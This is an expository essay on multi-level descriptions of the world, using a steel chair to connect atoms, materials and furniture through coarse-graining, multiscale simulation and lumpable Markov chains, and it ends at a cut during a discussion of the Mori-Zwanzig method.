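# Multi-level models of the world: how descriptions of chairs, materials and molecules map onto one another

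## Why does a reasoner smaller than the world need several levels of description?

A multi-level model describes the same part of the world in more than one degree of detail, and whoever uses it can carry conclusions from one description over to another. People do this constantly with ordinary objects. Take a steel chair with a frame of welded tubing, weighing about 5 kg. As furniture it is a seat 45 cm above the floor, with room for one adult and light enough to lift with one hand. As material it is a few metres of steel tube with a certain diameter, wall thickness and stiffness, and a load beyond which the tube stays bent. At the finest grain it is an enormous number of iron atoms with a little carbon among them, each atom with its own position and velocity, pushing and pulling on its neighbours. (Steel is a crystal lattice and strictly has no molecules, but "molecules" is the customary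 name for this kind of description.)

Each description makes different questions easy to answer. A host can use the furniture description to check whether there are enough places for dinner by counting chairs. If a heavy guest likes to tip back on the rear legs, an engineer can use the materials description to work out in a few lines whether the tube will bend permanently. Explaining why a pinch of carbon makes iron so much harder, or how rust starts at a scratch in the paint, requires thinking about atoms, because the answer can't be expressed in terms of seats and stiffness.

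According to John Wentworth's essay *Public Static*, an abstract model drops most of the information in a concrete one, but people can still use it to predict some aspects of the system reliably. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas very precisely from only its average energy, the number of its particles and a few other such figures. A street map of New York leaves out potholes and water mains, but a visitor can still use it to find the shortest way from Times Square to Central Park. Wentworth calls the questions people can still answer without the missing detail "queries", and each description of the chair can be used to answer a different set of them.

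### What full detail would cost

In principle the atoms settle everything about the chair, but there are far too many of them for a reasoner smaller than the world to list or simulate, so it needs the other two descriptions as well. A mole of iron weighs about 56 grams, so 5 kg of steel holds about 90 moles, or 5 × 10^25 atoms. At one byte per atom, which is far too little to record a position and a velocity, the list would fill some fifty trillion one-terabyte drives. Simulating the atoms would be even harder, because atoms in a solid vibrate roughly 10^13 times a second and a simulation has to update every atom several times within each vibration. A computer that managed 10^18 updates a second would need more than a hundred trillion years to predict one second of an empty chair's behavior.

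These are engineering limits for a single chair, but a reasoner modelling the whole world from inside it also faces a limit of principle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, explains this limit with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, can hold the whole game in his mind, and can think through what every sequence of button presses would do. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. *Embedded World-Models*, a version of the same material on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, adds that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which alone would be as big as she is.

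A small reasoner could still hold a correct model of a very large world, since the laws of physics and a statement of how the universe began may both be short. Demski and Garrabrant accept this possibility, but point out that such a reasoner could not work out most of what follows from the model, a condition they call logical uncertainty. Emmy might have the true theory of every atom in the chair and not know whether the chair will hold her. A bounded reasoner, then, is one with too little memory and computing time to represent the world in full detail, and coarser descriptions need less of both. Human beings are an extreme case. *Research Agenda*, a 2025 proposal for synthesising world models, starts from the observation that working memory severely limits the complexity of what people can reason about, and that they cope by chunking, or treating many details as one item.

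### States, maps and levels

A bounded reasoner needs to make predictions. A world model is whatever a reasoner uses to predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause; the web page *World model* gives predicting the results of candidate actions as its whole purpose. The host has a world model, since she expects that a chair moved to the table will stay there and that a guest will sit on it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. An agent that wants more accuracy but has a fixed memory must choose what to predict accurately.

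A level of description is a set of variables and rules for describing a system. At the furniture level, a chair's variables include where it stands, whether it is upright and whether anyone is on it, and one rule is that an upright, intact chair holds a sitter. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, the philosopher Christian List (2022) defines a level more exactly as a system of concepts and categories. One way to specify such a system is by the possibilities it distinguishes. Each level sorts all possible states of the world into classes, and someone using that level can distinguish states in different classes but not states in the same class. For example, moving one iron atom in the chair by a small fraction of the atom's width changes the chair's state at the physicist's level but not at the furniture level.

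The physicist's state is the low-level state, a detailed description of the system. The host's is the high-level state, a summary of it. A coarse-graining map is a function π from the set X of low-level states to the set Y of high-level states. It assigns to each low-level state the high-level state it counts as, and normally a great many low-level states map to the same high-level state. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, use the same construction in physics, where the two are usually called the microstate and the macrostate. There, measurements of limited precision amount to a many-to-one function of the exact state.

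For the chair, one such map runs from atoms to material. It divides the steel into about 640,000 cubes, each one millimetre across, and replaces the roughly 8 × 10^19 atoms in each cube with ten numbers for its temperature, displacement and stresses. The result takes up about 50 megabytes, which is smaller than the atomic description by a factor of 10^18. A second map runs from the cubes to the furniture description, which takes up perhaps a hundred bytes. Applying the first map and then the second gives a map from atoms to furniture.

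Probabilities carry over by addition. If p(x) is the probability of the low-level state x, then the probability of the high-level state y is

P(y) = Σ p(x), taken over all x with π(x) = y.

*Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining* (2011) contains this formula and the remark that "micro" and "macro" in such a scheme need not refer to size. The scheme requires only that each low-level state maps to exactly one high-level state.

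The map π does not specify how the summary changes over time. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats summarising states and summarising their dynamics as two independent mappings, since the first usually comes from observation or averaging and the second from fitting or simplifying a model. For example, the host could correctly map atoms to "upright" but be wrong that upright chairs hold sitters.

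The definition also doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. "The number of atoms in the left front leg is even" qualifies as a high-level variable under the definition above, but it is useless. Wentworth notes a related problem, that anything counts as a high-level model of anything if the queries can be whatever a summary happens to have information about. Some further condition is needed to select the summaries worth having, though it may select more than one for the same system. Shalizi and Moore point out that physicists describe the same fluid by bulk quantities such as total energy, by local densities that vary from place to place, or by the number of molecules in each range of position and velocity, and that theories of the bulk quantities and of the local densities have both passed their tests for many systems.

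The useful levels need not fall in a single order from finest to coarsest either. List observes that biology and geology may both lie above physics although neither lies above the other. The same can happen with descriptions of a steel chair. A scrap dealer describes it as 5 kg of a certain grade of steel, which would be equally true of the same tubes sawn up and thrown in a heap. The host, if she cares only about seating, distinguishes the chair from the heap but treats steel and plastic chairs alike, which the dealer would never do. Both descriptions are coarser than the atomic one, but neither is a coarser version of the other.

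### Other things called levels

People also use "level" for orderings that have little to do with how detailed a description is, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher of science Craver sorts the uses by what kinds of items are ranked, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items at the same level.

The simplest way to rank things into levels is by size. A chair and a large dog are at about the same level, and an iron atom is far below both. Some philosophers have hoped that laws and causes would mostly relate things of similar size. Craver replies that nobody has tested this and that counterexamples are easy to find, such as a five-millimetre louse that attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale.

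Ranking by part and whole gives a different result. A chair leg is at a lower level than the chair because it is part of the chair, but it cannot be ranked against a piano key, because neither is part of the other. Craver concludes that levels of this kind are local to one object and what it does. He also distinguishes properties that add up across the parts, such as the chair's mass, from those that depend on how the parts fit together. If the chair is sawn into pieces, they still weigh 5 kg in total, but they no longer work as a seat.

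A third habit is to rank the sciences. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed in 1958 that the world has six layers, from elementary particles up to societies, with a science for each. Craver objects that sciences and layers do not match one to one. Neuroscience covers several layers, from ions to the behaviour of whole animals, and several disciplines study the same cells with different tools. Similarly, metallurgists, ergonomists and furniture designers could all claim authority on the chair.

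For a bounded reasoner, the levels that matter are levels of detail in description. Craver mentions "levels of abstraction" only by name, but he discusses a similar idea, levels of realization. His example is the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Craver reads these as different ways of describing the same thing, the system as a whole. The three descriptions of the chair are similar. They are not related as part to whole, even though the chair consists of tubes and the tubes of atoms, because the materials description and the atomic description each cover the entire chair. List gives another reason to distinguish levels of description from parts and wholes. Borrowing an example from Jaegwon Kim, he points out that a slab of marble is hardly a higher-level thing than the smaller pieces of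 marble in it.

The distinction affects how we should talk about causes. The motion of the molecules in hot soup is the soup's heat, not a cause of it. Craver retells a story about an early cookbook that got this wrong, explaining that a microwave oven excites the molecules, which then rub together and heat the soup by friction. Likewise, when somebody pushes a chair across the room, its atoms do not drag it along, because the chair's motion is the motion of its atoms, described in fewer words.

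### The multi-level problem

A bounded reasoner keeps several models of the same chair. Demski and Garrabrant describe her as having several Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), each representing the world at a different level of accuracy. Her processing power is limited, so she has to use the rough ones most of the time and decide when to switch to a finer one.

The models do not correspond exactly. No exact set of atoms matches "the chair", because it is unclear whether to count the film of water on the steel, the paint that is about to flake off, or the oxygen that the rust has taken from the air. Several equally sensible mappings would differ over trillions of atoms. The host would never notice the difference, but translating "the chair is by the window" into a statement about atoms requires choosing one mapping.

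The models may also contradict each other. Suppose a crack has run halfway round the weld under the seat. In the furniture description, the chair is intact because it looks the same as it did yesterday, so it should hold a sitter. An engineer who adds the crack to the materials description calculates that the joint will give way. Demski and Garrabrant say that such a conflict can be harmless, because everyone understands that high-level models are approximations, or can signal a serious fault in either model. Here the fault is in the furniture model. But if the engineer predicts the collapse of a chair that people of all weights have sat on for twenty years, the first thing to check is the engineer's figures.

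They write that standard probability theory gives no very good account of this, and the formula for P(y) shows why. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would assign probabilities to low-level states and add them up to get every high-level probability. Her probabilities at different levels would always be consistent, so she would never have to choose between levels. A bounded reasoner cannot do the sum. She has learned one set of probabilities from sitting on chairs and another from tables of steel strengths, and nothing guarantees that the two are consistent. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shifts confidence between rival hypotheses, but the furniture and materials descriptions are not rivals, and both may be as good as such descriptions get. The rule also leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes, so by itself it cannot tell her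 whether the weld is worth an hour's calculation.

Many guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the reasoner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. That assumption fails when every hypothesis is a simplification. According to MIRI, the reasoner's probabilities may then swing back and forth forever or fail to match how often things happen, and its estimates of quantities that nobody observes directly may be poor.

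Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models. The host wants her guests to have chairs, for example, and no atom in the room is a chair. They see an advantage in this, because people can keep their values when their knowledge of the low level changes radically. When physicists replaced the indivisible atom with nuclei and electrons, and later found quarks inside the nuclei, nobody had to reconsider what chairs are for. It is harder to state the goal exactly, say for a machine that has to keep a room furnished. Someone would have to decide which arrangements of atoms count as chairs, including arrangements that no one has built yet, and whether it matters to the goal if chairs are in some sense less real than quarks. They would also have to decide what the machine should do if it improves its model and the better model has no chairs in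 it, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis. In a footnote, they also ask what happens to values when the high level changes radically instead.

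## How do engineers get from molecules to materials to a chair?

Engineers mostly work up one level at a time. They work out a few numbers at a fine level, use them at the next level up, and leave out the rest of the detail. A single leg of the steel chair shows how much this method can achieve. The leg is a tube 450 mm long and 25 mm wide, with a wall 1.5 mm thick. It weighs about 390 grams and contains about 4 × 10^24 atoms.

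### From a bond to a chair leg

When two neighbouring iron atoms are pulled slightly apart, a force pulls them back together, as in a stretched spring. UNSW's teaching page *bond energy* explains that for small stretches this force is proportional to the stretch, and that the constant of proportion is the bond's stiffness. For iron, a reasonable round figure for the stiffness is 50 newtons per metre, with neighbouring atoms about 0.25 nanometres apart.

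An engineer needs the stiffness of the material, and the usual measure is Young's modulus. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London define it as stress (force per unit area) divided by strain (the fractional change in length). Getting from the bond to the modulus takes a few lines if we pretend that the atoms sit on a simple cubic grid. Let S be the bond stiffness, a the spacing and F the force on each bond. Every bond stretches by F/S, so the strain is F/(Sa). Every bond also accounts for an area a² of the cross-section, so the stress is F/a². Dividing the stress by the strain gives

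E = S/a = 50 N/m ÷ 0.25 nm = 2 × 10^11 N/m², or 200 GPa.

Battaile, Bishop and Emery (2015), in *Direct numerical simulations of grain-scale crystal plasticity in engineering components*, got 197.6 GPa by a much more laborious method that started from simulated crystal grains. The short calculation is too rough to expect such close agreement, because iron's atoms don't sit on a simple cubic grid and a slightly different choice of bond stiffness would have moved its answer by tens of GPa.

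Young's modulus is all that the next step needs to know about the atoms. If someone presses on the end of a slender tube hard enough, the tube bows sideways and folds up. The load at which this happens is

P = π²EI/(KL)².

Here L is the length of the leg, and I measures how far the metal lies from the centre line of the tube. For this leg, I is 7.7 × 10^−9 m⁴. K depends on how the ends are held, and is 2 if the seat holds the top rigidly and the foot is free to move, which is a pessimistic assumption for a chair on a carpet. The result is about 19 kN, or the weight of nearly two tonnes. An 80 kg person puts about 200 N on each of the four legs, so the margin is nearly a hundredfold.

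Under that load the leg gets about four micrometres shorter, and each bond shrinks by about one part in 100,000, well within the range where bonds act like springs. The host doesn't need to know any of these numbers to rely on her rule that an upright, intact chair holds a sitter.

### Why steel bends so early

Suppose an 80 kg guest tips the chair back until the rear legs are 30 degrees from vertical. Each rear leg carries about 390 N, and part of that force now pushes across the tube and bends it. The stress in the steel near the seat reaches about 145 MPa. Mild steel starts to bend permanently at about 250 MPa, so the leg springs back. But a guest who rocks backwards and lands hard can double the load, which raises the stress to about 290 MPa and leaves the leg bent.

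The 250 MPa figure came from tests on steel. Calculating it from the atoms, as we did for stiffness, gives a value that is far too high. Permanent bending happens when planes of atoms slide over one another. In a perfect crystal, a whole plane would have to ride up over the bumps of the plane below and drop into the next set of hollows, so the resisting stress should rise and fall like a sine wave that repeats every atomic spacing. The wave's initial slope is the shear modulus G, which measures stiffness against sideways distortion, so its peak is about G/2π. The elastic figures from Battaile and colleagues imply a G of about 76 GPa, so a perfect crystal should not bend permanently until the stress reaches about 12 GPa.

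Mild steel yields in shear at roughly 125 MPa, a hundredth of the theoretical strength of a perfect crystal. Other metals show a similar gap. LibreTexts' *Dislocation Basis of Yield and Creep* puts the theoretical value for a typical metal at around 10 GPa and measured values at 10 to 100 MPa, and adds that more elaborate derivations lower the theoretical value only somewhat. If the chair leg were as strong as a perfect crystal, the bending calculation would imply that the chair could hold a person weighing about 13 tonnes, although the tube would buckle first.

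Real crystals contain dislocations, which are lines along which the rows of atoms fail to match up. One common kind is the edge of an extra half-plane of atoms wedged into the lattice. Under stress, the atoms beside the line need to shift only slightly for it to move by one atomic spacing. Once the line has crossed the whole crystal, one half of the crystal has slipped over the other by one spacing. Princeton University's *Plastic Deformation* compares this to moving a carpet by kicking a wrinkle from one side to the other, which takes much less effort than dragging the whole carpet.

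Anything that blocks the lines makes the metal stronger, including boundaries between crystal grains and particles of iron carbide. These particles are a large part of why a little carbon hardens iron. So the strength of the leg depends on structures between tens of nanometres and tens of micrometres across, much larger than an atom and much smaller than a tube. Two bars of the same composition can have nearly the same stiffness while one is several times stronger, because the maker cooled it faster or hammered it cold. An engineer can't tell the two bars apart by knowing the bonds between their atoms or their length and width.

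Engineers usually test samples of a material instead of calculating its strength. Gilman writes in *Electronic Basis of the Strength of Materials* that measuring strength is generally easier than doing the elaborate calculations that might predict it, but that the underlying physics is still useful for finding the limits.

### Passing numbers upward

Engineers can calculate a material's modulus from its bonds, then use the modulus to calculate a buckling load. This is an example of serial coupling, in which a calculation is run once at a fine level and its results are used as constants at a coarser one. The method can link very different scales. In the 1980s Enrico Clementi and his coworkers used quantum mechanics to calculate how a few water molecules interact, and fitted a simple force law to the results. They used this law to simulate many molecules and obtain water's viscosity, which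 they then used in a fluid-dynamics calculation to predict the tides in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts.

Steel is harder to describe than the water in the bay, which is the same everywhere for this purpose. It consists of grains, small crystals with different orientations, and each grain is stiffer in some directions than in others. Before an engineer can assign one modulus to "the steel", she needs a sample big enough to stand for the whole, called a representative volume element. Batterman and Green, in *Steel and bone*, quote Rodney Hill's classic 1963 definition. The sample must have the typical structure of the mixture and contain enough of the irregularities that its overall stiffness no longer depends on how one grips its surface. It must also be tiny compared with the chair leg, so that the engineer can treat it as a single point in her equations.

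How big is big enough? Battaile and colleagues measured this by simulating blocks of randomly oriented grains, a hundred times for each size.

| Grains in the block | Young's modulus (GPa) |
|---|---|
| about 64 | 185.2 |
| about 512 | 190.5 |
| about 4,100 | 193.9 |
| about 33,000 | 195.7 |
| extrapolated to infinity | 197.6 |

The stiffness calculated from 64 grains is within about 6% of the final value, and from 33,000 grains it is within 1%. If the grains in the chair are about 30 micrometres across, a one-millimetre cube of its steel contains roughly 36,000 of them. Describing the leg as a set of one-millimetre cubes therefore loses very little accuracy in stiffness.

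They then compared this averaged steel with a direct simulation of a beam of some 420,000 grains. Even after they smoothed the detailed results over blocks about two grains wide in each direction, the stress fluctuated by 10 to 20% over distances of several grains, but they called the averaged solution a "surprisingly good approximation". When they pulled and twisted a stainless-steel tube until it deformed permanently, however, a simple averaged model predicted the response to pulling reasonably well and the response to combined pulling and twisting less well. Once the metal yields, each grain's response depends on its orientation and on what has already happened to it, so a few constants fixed in advance can no longer describe it.

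Cracks cause a worse problem. TU Delft's *Key concepts*, from a textbook on modelling porous and composite materials, points out that a sample stops being statistically uniform when it contains a fracture comparable to it in size. Engineers could still average over a network of many fractures, but the weld under the seat has a single crack, and taking a larger sample does not help predict what that crack will do.

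### Running levels side by side

Continuum mechanics, the theory engineers use for beams and plates, treats matter as a smooth substance with no smallest length, so it cannot represent two atoms separating. But an atomic simulation of only the tip of a crack would leave out the stretched material around it, which supplies the energy to break the bonds. As the crack runs, its tip also sends stress waves into that material, and these change the load on the tip.

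Farid Abraham, Jeremy Broughton, Noam Bernstein and Efthimios Kaxiras dealt with this by running three descriptions at once in a single simulation, an approach called concurrent coupling. Their paper *Spanning the Length Scales in Dynamic Simulation* (1998) describes a thin slab of silicon with a small crack in the middle, which they pulled from both sides until it broke. They divided the slab as follows.

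| Region | Physics | Size | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the crack | Continuum elasticity on a mesh | 258,048 mesh points on each side | 0.7 s |
| Around the crack | Classical atoms under a hand-fitted force law | 1,032,192 atoms | 1.8 s |
| At one tip of the crack | Tight binding, an approximate quantum treatment of the electrons | about 280 atoms | 1.5 s |

The simulation is laid out this way because the methods need very different amounts of computing. Eight processors took almost as long to simulate 280 atoms in the quantum region as 24 processors took to simulate a million classical atoms. A companion article, *Spanning the continuum to quantum length scales in a dynamic simulation* (Abraham, Broughton and colleagues, 1998), describes the whole slab as equivalent to 11 million atoms, most of which the mesh replaced.

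The difficult part was joining the regions at their borders. The team shrank the mesh towards the atomic region until every mesh point there coincided with the resting place of an atom, then averaged the forces that the two descriptions gave across the border. They put this border far from the crack, where the two descriptions differed little. At the edge of the quantum region, cutting 280 atoms out of the crystal left dangling bonds, which would have upset the behaviour of the electrons. The team capped these bonds with artificial atoms that can form only one bond each, nicknamed "silogens", and placed them exactly on top of the neighbouring classical atoms. All three regions moved forward in the same small time steps, and the team recentred the quantum region on the crack tip every tenth step.

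The slab gave way when stretched by about 1.5%. The crack quickly reached 2,770 metres per second, 85% of the speed at which waves travel along a silicon surface. Stress waves passed from the atoms into the mesh with no visible reflection. Only one of the crack's two tips had a quantum region, but both advanced almost identically, which the team took as a sign that the quantum border was working. The fresh surfaces became rougher as the crack grew. The team read this as support for James Rice's suggestion that silicon forms dislocations at a crack tip, but that they are too slow to spread.

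Six years later one of the four, Bernstein (2004), gave a much less flattering account in *Multiscale Simulations of Fracture in Silicon*. Careful experiments had shown that driving the crack forward takes about 2.5 joules per square metre, close to the theoretical minimum of 2 to 3 for creating two new surfaces, but the simulations gave 8 to 130. The simulated tip had gone blunt and left voids and tangled material behind it, which took energy that a crack in real silicon doesn't need. The quantum region seemed to have made no difference to the results, and in hindsight the two matching tips showed that both sides of the border were wrong in much the same way.

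Bernstein traced the fault to the forces. With the hand-fitted law, the crack met an energy barrier at every atomic step, so the load built up until the tip emitted dislocations and went blunt. The original quantum calculation was too approximate to correct this. He used a more accurate one, enlarged the quantum region to between 1,000 and 2,000 atoms, and got a sharp crack with an atomically smooth surface, at almost exactly the theoretical minimum energy. The crack ran at about 2.5 kilometres per second, much as before, so the speed that had looked reassuring in 1998 was a poor test of whether the simulation produced the right kind of fracture. The new scheme had no well-defined total energy, and he had to check by trial that it stayed stable.

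He also dropped the continuum region. If a quantum step of one femtosecond takes 100 seconds to compute, a week of computing covers about six picoseconds. Sound travels only about 24 nanometres through silicon in that time, so nothing further away can affect the tip before the simulation ends. Classical atoms can easily fill a region of that size.

Chemists split large molecules in a similar way. To study a reaction in an enzyme, they use quantum mechanics for the few dozen atoms where bonds break and form, and a classical force law for the rest of the protein and the surrounding water. The quantum calculation includes the electric charges of the classical atoms. Where the border cuts through a bond, chemists often cap the loose end with a hydrogen atom, which does the same job as a silogen. Arieh Warshel and Michael Levitt introduced the approach in a 1976 study of the enzyme lysozyme, and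 in 2013 they shared a Nobel Prize with Martin Karplus for multiscale models of this kind.

### Where to put the fine detail

The silicon simulation suggests some working rules. The detailed method belongs where the coarse one fails, and combining them is worthwhile only if that region is small. If bonds were breaking throughout the slab, treating just a patch of it with quantum mechanics would be pointless. The border between methods belongs where both give the same answer, which the 1998 team ensured by matching the elastic constants of all three regions. The detailed region has to move if the coarse method starts failing somewhere else. The slowest method limits how much time anyone can simulate, and therefore how much of the surroundings can affect the result.

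Engineers often don't need to simulate the levels together. Bernstein notes that if the forces on the edge of the small region are predictable, engineers can impose them there and leave out everything beyond it. This is hard to do for the tip of a moving crack, because those forces keep changing and are difficult to predict.

To analyze the half-cracked weld under the seat, an engineer could model the frame as a handful of beams, find the force that reaches the weld, and apply it to a fine mesh of the joint alone. The guest sits down slowly compared with the speed of sound in steel, so the load on the joint is easy to predict. For the crack itself, she would look up the measured toughness of the steel, which already includes the effects of atoms and dislocations at the crack tip. She would need to model atoms only if she had to design a new alloy.

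Choosing among these techniques still takes judgement. *Beyond Reduction and Emergence* proposes a framework for matching multiscale methods to particular problems, but treats how to measure one scale's degree of independence from another as an open question.

### Force laws that a computer learns

The silicon simulations had a quantum patch because hand-fitted force laws were unreliable when bonds broke. Machine learning has made such patches less necessary. Researchers run quantum calculations on many small arrangements of atoms and train a model on the results to predict energies and forces. The model can then replace the quantum calculation, as Clementi's fitted force law did for water, but it is much more flexible than a formula with a few adjustable constants.

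Learned force laws save computing time because the work grows more slowly as atoms are added. Doubling the number of atoms multiplied the time by eight in the tight-binding method of 1998, but it only doubles the time with a typical learned force law, because the force on each atom depends on its near neighbours. In 2018 Bernstein and three colleagues published a learned force law for silicon that let them simulate brittle fracture without a quantum patch. Training sets have since become very large. Open Molecules 2025, which Meta released with academic partners, contains more than 100 million quantum calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms.

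With a learned force law, a researcher can pass results upward in a problem that used to require running two levels side by side. The law is only as accurate as the quantum calculations it was trained on, and its accuracy can fall sharply for arrangements of atoms unlike those in the training set, such as the odd ones a crack tip can produce. The middle level is still needed, because even if the forces were perfect and took little computation, a simulation of the chair leg would have to move 4 × 10^24 atoms.

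### Can the middle level be derived from below?

In *The Tyranny of Scales*, the philosopher of science Batterman (2011) argues from cases like steel that the large-scale behaviour of real materials reflects subtle factors that are practically invisible at the scale of atoms. Modellers who worked straight up from atoms therefore failed so often that physicists interested in bulk behaviour switched to working from the top down. Batterman thinks both approaches leave out the structures in between, which matter most. He and the philosopher Sara Green recommend working "middle-out", starting from grains, cracks and boundaries and connecting them to the levels on either side. They say an atomic model of a steel beam includes countless irrelevant details but misses the structures that determine how the beam behaves.

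Engineers can't simply average the atomic details, an approach that Franklin and Robertson, reviewing a later book by Batterman, call the answer of the naive reductionist. The philosopher Mark Wilson has explained that averaging assumes the material looks the same at every scale up to the one of interest. Scaling up from a small patch of perfect lattice in a steel rail therefore predicts a rail far more brittle than the real one. In a real rail, a blow sets dislocations moving, and their movement absorbs energy that would otherwise break the bonds. These defects, which let a chair leg bend at a hundredth of its ideal strength, also keep it from shattering. Wilson instead proposes a set of sub-models, each describing the behaviour that dominates at its own scale and each used to correct the others.

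The chair leg example does not support Batterman and Green's claim that a direct approach from the atoms would get even the elastic properties of steel wrong. For sound steel, a one-line estimate from the bonds was about right, and grain structure changed the modulus by only a few percent in simulations by Battaile and colleagues, although those simulations started from grains and so are themselves a middle-out calculation. The estimate would not hold for steel full of voids and small cracks. For strength, Batterman and Green's objection is correct, as the factor of a hundred shows.

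Franklin (2021), in *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, accepts most of this as advice to modellers. Nobody who wants to predict how steel bends should start with a perfect lattice and scale it up. But he denies that this refutes a more modest reductionism, which holds that we can explain from lower-level descriptions why the middle-level variables work so well. His chapter, in *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Alastair Wilson (2024), tries to give such an explanation for dislocations.

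The explanation relies on a model by Rudolf Peierls and Frank Nabarro. Two energies compete in a dislocation. Atoms that are out of line with their neighbours cost energy, which tends to keep the mismatched strip narrow. Straining the crystal on either side also costs energy, which tends to spread the strip out. The strip settles at the width where the total is lowest, and that width depends on only a few properties of the lattice. Most of what individual atoms do makes no difference to it. Because the lattice consists of separate atoms, the dislocation also has to climb over a small energy hump with each step. The stress needed to push it over is

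σ = [2G/(1 − ν)] × exp[−2πd/((1 − ν)b)].

Here d is the distance between the sliding planes, b is the length of one step, and ν is Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched (about 0.29 for steel). With d equal to b and the shear modulus from before, the formula gives about 30 MPa. Halving d raises this to 2.5 GPa. Franklin uses this sensitivity to explain, from the lower-level description, why metals bend while ceramics crack before their dislocations can move. The ratio of d to b is large in metals and small in ceramics.

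This is a success for him. A few facts about the lattice lower the predicted strength from 12 GPa to the measured range, and they also explain why an engineer can treat dislocations as objects in their own right. More detailed work supports the same view. Chen simulated dislocations in iron atom by atom, used the results to build a rule for when a single crystal of iron will yield, and found good agreement with experiment. But many calculations for metals with iron's crystal structure have put the stress needed to move a dislocation at two to three times the value that experiments imply near absolute zero.

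But a chair leg is more complicated than a single pure crystal. The 250 MPa in the engineer's table also depends on how many dislocations the tube contains, how large its grains are and where its carbides lie, all of which depend on how the steel was rolled and welded. The atoms in the leg determine these features, but the laws that govern iron atoms allow both a soft tube and a hard one. To find out which she has, the engineer must examine a polished sample under a microscope or bend a piece of the tube until it yields.

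## When can a high-level description predict without the details?

The stiffness and dimensions of a chair leg are good enough to predict when it will buckle, but not when it will stay bent. There is an exact test for whether a summary like this is sufficient for a given prediction.

### Two routes to one prediction

Suppose the host wants to know whether a chair that is standing today will be standing tomorrow. With unlimited computing power, she could take the position and velocity of every atom in the room, apply the laws of physics for a day, and check whether the result counts as a standing chair. Or she could note that the chair is standing now and apply a rule about furniture. She can safely ignore the atoms if both routes always give the same answer:

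π(Φ(x)) = Ψ(π(x)) for every low-level state x.

Here x is the exact state today, and Φ is the low-level law that turns it into tomorrow's exact state. As before, π is the coarse-graining map, and Ψ is the high-level rule that turns today's summary into tomorrow's. On the left side we predict in full detail and then summarise, while on the right we summarise first and then predict. When the two sides are equal, mathematicians say the operations commute. If they are equal for one step from every state, they are equal for any number of steps.

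A suitable rule Ψ exists if the map and the physics ensure that any two low-level states with the same summary today also have the same summary tomorrow. If one standing chair is about to collapse and another isn't, no rule that starts from "standing" can predict both outcomes correctly.

A high-level description is closed if people can predict its future state from its present state as well as they could from the low-level details. If the low-level law involves chance, predictions from the high-level state and from the details must give the same probabilities. A similar comparison, with an intervention in place of the passage of time, tests whether people can use the description to act as well as to predict.

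### A chair with a hidden crack

The test takes a simple form for a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on where it is now. Write p(x′|x) for the probability of moving from state x to state x′, and sort the states into groups. The grouped description is closed if, for any two groups A and B,

Σ p(x′|x), taken over all x′ in B, is the same for every x in A.

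In words, all the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to every other group. How they move within their own group makes no difference. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell call this property lumpability in their textbook on Markov chains. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) work out the smallest interesting case, which has three states a, b and c. The only condition for grouping a with b is that p(c|a) = p(c|b).

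A description of a chair can fail this test. Suppose that each month a sound chair has a 0.02 probability of developing a hidden crack and otherwise stays sound, while a cracked chair has a 0.1 probability of collapsing and otherwise stays standing. The host can't see the crack, so she groups sound and cracked chairs together as "standing". No single probability of collapse is right for this group, because the probability is 0 for a sound chair and 0.1 for a cracked one.

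If the chair starts out sound, the risk changes as follows.

| Months it has stood | Probability that it is now cracked | Probability of collapse in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.0080 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| 20 | 0.170 | 0.0170 |
| 50 | 0.198 | 0.0198 |

The monthly risk rises towards 0.02 and levels off. By then one in five standing chairs is cracked, and that proportion stays constant because the numbers of sound and cracked chairs both fall by 2% a month.

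The host can repair her description in two ways. She can have someone inspect the weld, which adds the missing variable and restores the three-state chain. Or she can remember how long ago someone last found the chair sound and look up the risk in the table. Remembering only partly makes up for the missing variable. After ten months the table gives a risk of 0.0125, but an inspector who has just looked at the weld would say either 0 or 0.1.

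Predicting from a coarser description can also take more memory than predicting from the full detail. Rosas and colleagues describe a three-state chain in which an observer who sees the full detail needs to distinguish only two situations to make the best possible forecast. An observer who sees the states only in groups has to count how long the system has stayed in one group, and the count can matter however high it gets.

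Sometimes a grouped chain needs no memory only because of how it started. Suppose the host buys from a second-hand dealer whose stock contains one cracked chair for every four sound ones. The risk of collapse is 0.02 in every month, and knowing how long the chair has stood doesn't improve her forecast. A chain like this is weakly lumpable, meaning that some starting mixture removes the need for memory. The condition on total probabilities guarantees strong lumpability, which means that no memory is needed whatever the mixture. If the dealer mends a few chairs, the host again needs to know how long her chair has stood to make the best forecast she can. Even with the original stock, the inspector can make better forecasts than she can.

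### Why missing detail turns into memory

In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori showed that something similar happens in physical systems generally. Their method starts from the exact equations for every variable and keeps only a chosen few variables. A physicist first solves for the discarded variables, whose present values depend on their starting values and on how the kept variables have affected them since. Substituting this solution into the remaining equations gives an exact law for the kept variables. The law has three parts, which depend respectively on the kept variables' present values, their past values, and the unknown starting values of the discarded variables. Physicists usually treat the last part as random noise.

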